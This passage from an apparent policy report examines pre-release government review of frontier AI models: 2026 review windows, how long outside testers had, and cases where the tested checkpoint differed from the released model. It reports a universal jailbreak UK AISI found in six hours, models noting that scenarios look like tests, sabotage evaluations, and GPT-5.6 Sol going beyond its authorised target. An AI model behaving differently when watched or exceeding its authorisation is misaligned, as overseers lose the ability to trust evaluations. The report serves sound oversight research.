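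The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets a maximum of 30 days of access and no minimum, so two days would comply. According to the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, the public typically gets a model some time after trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, so the delay before public release can exceed 30 days.

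The order also lets a developer ask, while a model is still in development, whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) bases the answer on a classified process for testing hacking ability and has no deadline for giving it. A developer that asks 30 days before its planned release and gets an answer after three weeks has nine days left for the review.

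The text sets no test for whether a submission is complete, no grounds for an extension and no consequence when the period ends. It gives developers no rights they could enforce in court, and it bars officials from treating this part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing.

Officials had until 1 August 2026 to design a framework to put this into practice. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they had met the deadline but that the White House would not disclose the contents or say when companies would start using the framework. Most of what outsiders know comes from people whom officials briefed. In Axios' *Scoop*, these people said that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and only those with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. They said that it does not clearly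 define either condition, and that the models would sit in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. They described no completeness test.

Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. This makes it more likely that officials will test what users get, but it can shorten the review. If a developer finishes a model ten days before its planned release and submits that version, officials have ten days to review it, or 30 if the developer delays the release by 20 days.

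The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). By then six companies had signed a separate one-page agreement with the White House, promising internal controls and outside audits (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the companies set dates for carrying out the agreement, including 31 December for hiring an external auditor. None of those dates concerns how long the government may examine a model before release.

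CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has voluntary agreements with every major American developer. It has completed more than 40 assessments, some on model versions with weakened safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave access "prior to and following" public release. That wording doesn't commit either company to any number of days of access before release.

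Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must write a safety report on each such model before placing it on the market, and give the report to the EU's AI Office by then. In some cases they can send the full report up to 15 business days later, if they provide an interim version on time. The AI Office does not have to accept the report before the model goes on the market, so no review clock depends on whether the report is complete.

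The code is more demanding about testing. In a passage that miclchen quotes, it treats "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and methods. A 30-day period contains 20 to 22 business days before subtracting holidays, so a developer that gave full access for the whole American window would just about meet the European figure, but would fall short if the access started working a week late.

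California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows SB 53. For reporting serious incidents, California generally allows 15 days and New York 72 hours. Neither law gives officials time to examine a model before release.

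| Arrangement | Date it counts from | Time to examine the model before release | Completeness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Planned release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days | None in the order |
| CAISI agreements | Public release | Access before release, with no stated length in the terms quoted above | None in those terms |
| EU Code of Practice | Placing the model on the EU market | At least 20 business days for most evaluations, but none for the AI Office | None before release |
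| SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified model | None | None |
| RAISE Act | Release, from January 2027 | None | None |

### How long outside testers have really had

Testers have usually had less than half of the 20 business days. The table uses the dates that miclchen collected from system cards and METR's reports. The last column counts weekdays, though testers may have worked weekends.

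| Model and release | Tester | Reported access | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | "15 days" (OpenAI) or "three weeks" (METR) | 11 or 15 |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | First checkpoint on 10 July; evaluation took three weeks | 20, of which about 15 for the evaluation |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | From 22 September | 5 |
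| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | First checkpoint on 24 January | 8 at most |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |

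miclchen's list ends with GPT-5.5 and includes only models for which somebody published a length of access, so it may not be typical. Even the published lengths are hard to compare. OpenAI's 15 days for o3 match METR's three weeks if OpenAI counted working days, but if it counted calendar days, the two accounts differ by almost a week. A rule about access would have to settle this.

GPT-5 is the only case that reaches 20 business days, and only when counting from the first checkpoint to the day before release. METR sent OpenAI its preliminary results on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days to act on them.

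The testing windows did not lengthen as models became more capable. UK AISI had eight days for Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released 73 days after Opus 4.5. Testers may get more done in three days on a successor than on an unfamiliar model, because they can rerun the tests they built for the previous one. But reused tests are the most likely to miss a new kind of behaviour. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that testers with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses with existing tools, but usually cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

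According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, Apollo Research's preliminary tests found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model's outputs often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. Good behaviour in such tests is weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. Apollo thought it would need lengthy further experiments to learn much more, so Anthropic released the model without a formal assessment from Apollo.

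A completeness check would probably not have helped, since Apollo lacked time and a suitable method, not paperwork. Deeper access might have helped. Charnock and colleagues describe white-box access, which lets testers inspect and alter a model's internal workings, and cite evidence that it can reveal behaviour that testers miss when they only question the model. But testers need time to use that access too. A review rule should at least let a tester report that it could not reach a finding, so that nobody takes the end of the review period to mean that the tester found no problems.

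### The review of GPT-5.6

The first prominent government review to follow the order started before the framework existed. It also came after an unusual intervention against a different company, Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) says that another company had found a way around Fable's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier evaluations. De Mooy (2026) says in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the shutdown lasted 19 days.

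On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department acted, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's announcement, which said the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, had told it which partners were taking part, and was starting with a limited preview "at their request". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

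The 12-day wait is well under 30 days, but the order sets no limit for the stage in which it happened. The order counts its 30 days back from the release to trusted partners on 26 June, and the government asked for its delay after that point. Officials also could not have had 30 days under the order before the preview, because the president had signed it only 24 days earlier.

Outsiders cannot work out how long the review took without knowing when officials first examined the model. De Mooy concludes that the start of the clock, the grounds for extending it and what happened when it expired were all undefined. The published dates support her conclusion. On 26 June, neither OpenAI nor its customers could have known whether the wait would be a week or two months.

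OpenAI described the limited launch as a response to a request, and the order gave officials no power to insist. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic served as an implicit threat. The timing makes it plausible that this influenced OpenAI, but that is an inference. A company with a model that is good at hacking could also want the government's backing for a staged release.

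### Disagreement over informal licensing

The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto licensing". *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls it a de facto involuntary licensing regime and cites both Fable and GPT-5.6. Just Security, a legal and policy site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory pre-clearance without a basis in statute, which the order does not invoke.

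A formal licensing law would normally require officials to apply a stated standard, give reasons and defend their decisions in court, protections that an informal request lacks. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a state's film censorship partly because the censor did not have to decide promptly or justify a ban in court. Courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech, but if it does, a licensing law with no time limit would be easier to challenge.

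De Mooy accepts that security reviews are reasonable but wants a fixed limit on their length. Once that limit passed, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a defined legal power and stated its grounds, much as in merger review. Release by default is less dangerous for closed models than for models with published weights, because a developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic had to. The framework reportedly covers only closed models. Withdrawal still cannot undo an attack already carried out with the model's help, and it disrupts customers who depend on the model.

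Large developers have not generally opposed testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a proposal from OpenAI to write state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act into federal law, override the states, and make a stronger CAISI the government's main evaluator. A company that releases several models a year would find one federal process easier than differing state rules and phone calls from officials.

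Smaller companies have a different complaint, which is that the review framework is secret. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The secrecy has little effect on those developers for now, since open models reportedly fall outside the framework. It matters more to a small company planning its first advanced closed model, because the company cannot schedule a review under rules that only its larger rivals have read.

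Many civil society groups want the review to be stronger. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for "structured pre-deployment assurance" in place of voluntary oversight led by developers (*Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models*, 2026), and the group applauded the order in June (Rocco, *New Executive Order Strengthens AI Oversight and Cybersecurity as Technology Advances*). Sexton wants mandatory vetting, and wants decisions to block a model to be time-limited and reversible where possible. He thinks CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for this and proposes at least $100 million a year.

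He also criticises the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress under which licensed private auditors would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The bill would not require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), one of the bill's authors was reworking it that month, after elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress.

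The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision, and acknowledges that this would take more time and resources. The extra step would fit in a 30-day window only if the centres worked alongside the officials or finished before the window opened.

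*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, prefers the September agreement and its private auditors to government licensing. But it too complains that companies cannot tell when, or on what grounds, the government may intervene.

### What a complete submission could contain

A published list of what officials need would answer part of that complaint and give the clock a definite start. Charnock and colleagues sort the information a developer can share into training data, deployment settings, the developer's own test results, and safeguards, each at three levels of detail. The draft below combines their categories with the practice of the nuclear and drug regulators. Staff would confirm only that each item is present and usable, and leave judging its quality to the review.

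| Item | What the developer sends | First check, within two working days | When it is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | A label for the exact checkpoint, and a list of any training still planned | The label matches the model that staff can reach | Day 0 |
| Access | Working accounts with enough capacity, including a version without refusal training and a way to switch off filters | A short trial of the planned tests runs | Day 0 |
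| Deployment settings | The standing instructions, tools, permissions and sampling settings that users' copies will have | The documents are there and readable | Day 0, provisional if necessary |
| Safeguards | A list of filters, monitoring and refusal training, with known weaknesses | The list is there and staff can trigger the filters | List on day 0; measured performance by day 10 |
| Developer's own tests | Methods, sample sizes and results, including results that conflict | Each risk area has a result or a date for one | Finished tests on day 0; the rest by day 10 |
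| Bridging evidence | Comparisons, if any result comes from an earlier checkpoint | The comparison exists | Day 0 |
| Training data | Topics left out and topics with dangerous uses left in | The summary is there | Day 10 |
| Release plan | Dates for partners and the public, and whether the weights will be public | The dates are there | Day 0 |
| Contact | A named engineer who can answer questions | The person replies within a day | Day 0 |

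Access to the model matters most, because nobody can test a model from its documents. If staff had only the ordinary version, which is trained to refuse dangerous requests, they could not tell whether it was unable to help with such a request or had refused. Charnock and colleagues also recommend letting testers read the model's reasoning, which helps them tell refusals from real limits.

Training data can wait because reviewers can start most tests without it, and it is among the information developers most want to protect. Charnock and colleagues suggest time-limited accounts, audit trails and confidentiality agreements for the more sensitive items. They also note that testers with little time can't make much use of extensive documents. A government with 30 days should therefore ask for less than the nuclear regulator does.

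The list could be shorter for a small update. Charnock and colleagues consider simple question-and-answer access and minimal information suitable for a minor change or a low-risk model, and reserve full internal access for cases such as a sharp jump in capability. The developer would then have an incentive to call every change minor, so the officials should choose the level of access and information.

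### Whether the clock should wait for all of it

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 September and opens access on 2 August, but does not send the tool settings until 9 August. Under the order as written, officials have 23 days with the full submission. If the clock started only when everything had arrived, they would have 30 days and the partners would get the model on 8 September. The developer's omission would delay its own release by a week, so it would have good reason to check the submission beforehand. The public could also count from a single date.

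However, some items do not exist until late in development. In the invented case with three versions, the final safeguards were not ready until day 24, and starting the clock then would have pushed the answer to day 54. Developers would resist a month's delay for every model, and under a voluntary scheme they could decline to take part. Officials could also find a submission incomplete because they were busy or disliked the company. A secret finding of incompleteness from an administration that has recently taken a competitor's models offline would be hard to tell from a refusal of permission.

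A better rule would start the clock when the day 0 items had arrived and make the rest due by day 10. If any of the rest were late, the clock would stop until they arrived. Officials would have two working days to send one list of what was missing, and if they sent nothing, the clock would run from the day of submission. The list would be binding only for deciding when the clock starts, so officials could still ask anything during the review. This avoids the problem that a single list would have caused with thalidomide.

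For this to work, the developer has to agree not to release the model until the period is over, much as merging companies sign timing agreements. In return, it would get a deadline that officials could not move without publishing a reason. OpenAI had no such deadline in June. A developer racing a competitor might still refuse, and a government without a licensing law could then respond only with the informal pressure that the critics object to.

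## Cases in which the tested model was not the released model

Developers have repeatedly released models that differed from the versions they or outsiders had tested. This became a public controversy on 11 April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety tests. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

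According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a former technical employee said that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then kept developing the models, which the employee called bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* also reports that OpenAI defended its testing of "near final" models.

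In these outlets' accounts, neither side named a checkpoint or gave scores for two versions of the same model, so outsiders could not tell who was right. OpenAI's answer is plausible for general ability, which may barely change in the last few days of training. It is less reassuring about refusals, because safety training often comes late.

Testers also complained that OpenAI sometimes cited an earlier model's capabilities instead of testing the new model, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). To find out the most a model could do in the wrong hands, a developer can train it further on dangerous material and then test it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o, an older model, but none for o3-mini. This gap is much larger than the one between two checkpoints of the same model, and OpenAI's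 answer about checkpoints doesn't address it.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI's release of o1 four months earlier, in December 2024, supports the former employee's criticism. The system card included tests for dangerous capabilities, and readers noticed that o1 did worse than its preview version on several of them. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run these tests on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions. He said the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way" and that he did not know why OpenAI had not communicated this better.

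In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi collected these posts and objected that the card presented the results as o1's. He asked OpenAI which parts of the card described the released model, but had received no substantive reply when he published two days later.

Roon defended the tests by saying they are meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off its abilities. But a developer that wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous needs to test a version at least as capable as the one it releases, because a low score from a weaker version doesn't rule out a higher score from the released one. Zvi did not think the released o1 belonged in OpenAI's "high" risk category, but he thought the same mistakes could one day put a more dangerous model in the wrong category.

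### Early versions sent to outside testers

The o1 tests were OpenAI's own. Outside testers have also received earlier versions, and developers have usually said so in their system cards.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) states that METR evaluated "an earlier checkpoint" of the model. METR ran quick experiments with agent software it had designed for o1, and estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks of about 30 minutes. This placed GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1, in line with the results OpenAI had shared.

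OpenAI also ran automated tests for dangerous capabilities throughout training, and once more on the model it launched. These tests could catch a late change only in the abilities they cover, and METR's estimate still applies to the earlier checkpoint. The difference between the two versions probably mattered little here, because METR found GPT-4.5 weaker than o1, which people could already use, so a small late improvement would not have made GPT-4.5 the most capable model available.

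Anthropic gave UK AISI what it called an "early snapshot" of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the passages that miclchen quotes, Anthropic acknowledges "fairly short notice" but does not say how the snapshot differed from the released model.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model behaved more consistently than its predecessors when the company's automated tester repeated a conversation or varied it slightly. This is another reason to think that tests before release would reflect later behaviour, but it is evidence about a single version. Two snapshots could each behave consistently and still differ from one another.

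UK AISI compared two versions of Claude Opus 4.5, but only on one subject. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pre-release snapshot called Opus 4.5 Preview. The researchers had it act as a research assistant inside an AI company and looked for signs that it would sabotage safety research. They found none, although the model often refused to help with research it considered inappropriate.

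They also tested whether models could tell a simulated task from real use. For one of these comparisons they could not use the preview, so they used the released Opus 4.5 instead. They considered this acceptable because the two versions had given "very similar results" on related measures.

This supports the view that a late snapshot can stand in for the release. But recognising a test is different from deciding whether to sabotage research. Souly and colleagues do not report running the sabotage scenarios on the released model, so the sabotage finding applies directly only to the preview.

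### GPT-5.5 and its safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, two weeks after SecureBio finished testing two pre-release checkpoints. SecureBio took its benchmark scores from the later checkpoint, and three of its biologists spent about 22 hours in total in open-ended conversation with both. The later checkpoint scored 52% on a test of practical virology, higher than any expert who had taken the test.

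SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filters for dangerous biological content turned off but the model's own refusal training still in place. This version was neither what users would get nor a fully unrestricted model. It fully or partly refused 23% of attempts at a task on getting DNA orders past screening, and it refused so often on most protein-design tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from them. It refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4, but the GPT-5.4 figure included the effect of filters. SecureBio concluded that it could not tell how reliably GPT-5.5 would refuse once released.

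SecureBio disclosed that the filters were off. It is still unknown whether the weights changed between 9 April and the release, and by how much.

UK AISI's experts tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against use for hacking and, in six hours, found a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards whatever the request is about. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including ones in which the model worked through several steps as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times.

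Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration issue prevented the institute from verifying whether the final version worked. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking.

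The released safeguards were therefore probably stronger than those UK AISI broke, since OpenAI had changed them in response. But blocking the jailbreaks already found does not show how long an expert would need to find another. The only independent measurement of that effort was UK AISI's six-hour result, which was for the safeguards OpenAI later replaced. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, accepts that the new safeguards may be robust and that monitoring accounts adds protection, but objects that the public has to take OpenAI's word for this.

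### Claude Mythos Preview

A tester ran the same test on two versions of Claude Mythos Preview and published both results. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to about 50 companies, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The companies were to use it to secure their own products, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

UK AISI had tested the model before that. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's network. The model starts with some access and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared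 with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The model could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", whose target is an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network that it had to cross first. The institute therefore warned that the failure did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Later, Anthropic gave the institute a newer checkpoint. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the new results, along with those for GPT-5.5:

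| Simulation | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower" | Never finished | 3 of 10 | Never finished |

With only ten attempts, chance may explain part of the rise from three to six. The result on "Cooling Tower" is harder to dismiss, because no model, including the first checkpoint, had finished it before. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can change AISI's estimates of what the best AI systems can do, even without a new model release.

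Anthropic's Glasswing partners had the stronger version of Mythos. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the "early" version came from an internal checkpoint, while the "April" version is the one Anthropic released to Glasswing participants on 7 April. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* also says that the partners received the checkpoint with the better results.

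UK AISI's first post therefore understated what the partners' model could do. The institute published it after the announcement and called the model Claude Mythos Preview without mentioning a checkpoint, so a reader would naturally have assumed that the score of 3 in 10 was for the model the partners were using.

#### How people confused the two versions

After OpenAI released GPT-5.5, some commentators argued that Anthropic had exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many hacking tests and its release had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to the existence of two versions of Mythos Preview. Some of the published scores came from the early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5 but was not the version the partners had.

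Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Because the intervals overlap, the index alone does not establish how far apart the two models are, but Mythos Preview scores higher on the newer benchmarks that still leave room for improvement.

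People also disagreed for reasons other than the mix-up of versions. On several of the benchmarks that people first used for the comparison, the best models scored close to the maximum, so a better model could score only slightly higher. Epoch AI also found that the evidence for Mythos Preview's advantage was much weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Partners may have found some of the extra flaws only because they were spending more on the search.

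#### Which version METR measured

METR also evaluated the early version, in March 2026, before the partners received theirs. Since May, METR has labelled the entry "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" in its chart of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It estimated that the model could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time.

The label shows the version to anyone who checks the chart, but people who repeat the number can easily leave the label out. The April version might well have scored higher, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so a second test might not have shown the difference.

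The choice of version makes little difference to METR's overall trend. AISI calculated from METR's results that the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024 without Mythos Preview, and every 4 months with it. The version matters much more to a government deciding who should have access to this particular model.

### Benchmark scores and products

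Developers also publish benchmark scores to show how capable a model is. In these cases, the tested model tends instead to be stronger than the released one, because the company has a reason to test its strongest version and sell a cheaper one.

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Epoch AI then ran the released model on FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. The model scored about 10%, well below the highest score OpenAI had claimed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* attributes the higher score to a version that used more computing power than the one OpenAI launched.

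But the two tests also differed in other ways. *Behind the Numbers* (GizmoTechGuru, 2025) reports Epoch AI's suggestion that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, allowed the model more computation for each answer, or used a different set of problems (180 in one edition and 290 in the other). OpenAI had also published a lower score in December that matched Epoch AI's. The difference in scores is real, but it doesn't show how much the model itself had changed.

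In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored very high on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. In April 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, pointed out that the released o3 was a different model.

Meta's Llama 4, also from April 2025, is a clearer case. Meta promoted the model's ranking on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. GizmoTechGuru reports that Meta then admitted that the scores it cited came from a different version than the one it gave developers.

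OpenAI now discloses some of these differences in advance. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort" and may differ slightly from those of the model in ChatGPT, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). Effort is how much computation the model spends on an answer. A maximum is useful to a safety reviewer but can mislead a customer who will use a lower setting.

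Two products can also have the same weights but different settings. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 run with more parallel computation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that the company generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for the Pro version, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computation could materially change the risk. This policy is reasonable if the company correctly predicts where the difference matters.

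*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a forum post, criticized OpenAI's handling of an earlier Pro model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Its authors could not find any public safety tests of Pro, as distinct from GPT-5.4 Thinking. They suspected that OpenAI had not tested Pro as thoroughly, but acknowledged that it might have run tests without publishing them. They also thought a catastrophe very unlikely, largely because OpenAI's existing filters would also apply to Pro.

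### Disclosed, measured and alleged gaps

| Case | What testers or the developer tested | What is known about the released version |
|---|---|---|
| **Measured** | | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Early checkpoint | Better in both simulated attacks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | Pre-release snapshot | Very similar at recognising tests; no published comparison on sabotage |
| o3 on FrontierMath, 2025 | Probably a version with more computation | Lower score, but the tests differed too |
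| **Disclosed but not measured** | | |
| o1, 2024 | Earlier checkpoint | Better, according to an OpenAI employee after the release |
| GPT-4.5, 2025 | Earlier checkpoint (METR) | OpenAI reran its automated tests; METR's estimate covers only the checkpoint |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Early snapshot (UK AISI) | No comparison in the passages quoted above |
| Llama 4 on LMArena, 2025 | A version other than the one developers got | Different, as Meta admitted afterwards |
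| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Two checkpoints without biological filters (SecureBio) | Has the filters; no comparison of the weights |
| GPT-5.5 safeguards, 2026 | An earlier configuration (UK AISI) | Blocks the known serious jailbreaks, according to OpenAI |
| **Alleged** | | |
| OpenAI models in the Financial Times report, 2025 | Unnamed checkpoints | Nearly identical, according to OpenAI |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Critics found no separate public tests |

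The Financial Times case belongs among the allegations only because the size of the gap is in dispute. OpenAI did not deny testing checkpoints.

The size and direction of the change varied across the measured cases. The later Mythos Preview was more dangerous than the tested one, Opus 4.5 had hardly changed in the one respect that the institute compared, and o3 did worse after its release. So nobody can correct an old result by assuming, say, that the released model is slightly better. Someone has to test the later version, at least briefly.

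For a safety review, a released model that is stronger than the tested one is more dangerous than one that is weaker. If o3's preview had passed a test for dangerous capabilities, the weaker product would probably have passed it too. The first Mythos Preview result did not provide the same assurance, because the partners received a more capable model than the one tested.

### How common such gaps are

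Outside testers several times tested a version of a model other than the one released, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the published detail concerns these two companies.

These cases do not show what share of models were released in a different version from the one tested. Nobody publishes a complete list of which version each tester received, and companies that publish long system cards are likely to be overrepresented among these cases. If a developer says nothing about outside testing, its tested and released versions may match, or nobody outside the company may have tested the model.

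It is even harder to say how often a gap is large enough to matter. Only Mythos Preview has a published before-and-after result on a dangerous ability, and that result may have attracted attention because the change was large. Testers who rerun a test and find no difference have less reason to publish. But testers usually lose the chance to check after the release date, and a large change that nobody measured would also be missing from the table.

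## Specifying exactly what is under review

Differences in filters, computing power or supporting software can also change a test result, so a checkpoint label would not have settled all of these cases. A record of what is under review therefore has to cover every part of the released system that can change a result.

### The parts that change results

The first thing to specify is the model's weights, because a change to them can affect every result. OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These are different models, so the gap is probably larger than it would be between two checkpoints of the same model. But the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview also performed differently in simulated attacks.

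The same weights can also run at different numerical precision. Storing each number with fewer digits saves memory but loses some detail. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared a small open model, Qwen3-4B, at 16 bits and at lower precision. At 4 bits it complied with 161 of 300 deceptive requests, up from 128 at 16 bits, and with 57 of 300 harmful requests, up from 44, though the second increase could be chance. At 8 bits it complied with more deceptive requests than at 16 bits but slightly fewer harmful ones. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) notes that earlier findings are mixed and that larger models have behaved more consistently than small ones. The effect on a leading commercial model may therefore be smaller, but reviewers should still test at the precision users will get.

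System instructions are text that the developer places before every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety instructions on its consumer site, claude.ai, improved the model's handling of harmful requests compared with direct access without them, though the card's summary gives no figure. Instructions can also make behaviour worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes went beyond what users intended, and that this could be more pronounced when the instructions stressed persistence. Anthropic deliberately leaves out the instructions in its tests on suicide and self-harm, to see the model's underlying tendencies, so those results describe a different system from the one on claude.ai.

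The reasoning-effort setting can change a capability score a lot. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 17.5% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort with the same software. It scored 35.2% with reasoning set to "none", so reviewers cannot assume that a lower setting always gives a weaker model. Refusals may change less. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.45% of prohibited requests in its standard mode and 99.06% when it reasoned for longer, a difference within the margins of error.

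OpenAI measured the same attack with its safety filters' blocking turned off and on. Its automated search found a universal jailbreak with which GPT-5.6 Sol could solve 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark when the filters blocked nothing. With blocking on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first, and never after OpenAI improved its safeguards. The final figure covers only that attack. UK AISI found other universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and expects more. OpenAI also tunes some filters separately for each model, because they look for patterns in that model's internal activity. New weights could therefore make an unchanged filter less effective.

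Tools and surrounding software can matter even more than effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the test's standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later saw a similar effect with Astra, which scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting when the software kept its reasoning.

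Limits on who may use a model matter because developers relax the filters for some customers. OpenAI lets vetted security researchers do some work that it blocks for everyone else, such as large-scale searches for software flaws. It does not appear to publish separate jailbreak results for these researchers. Their chance of success presumably lies between the 83% without blocking and the much lower figures with it, but that range is too wide to be of much use to a reviewer.

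### Why reviewers may need two versions

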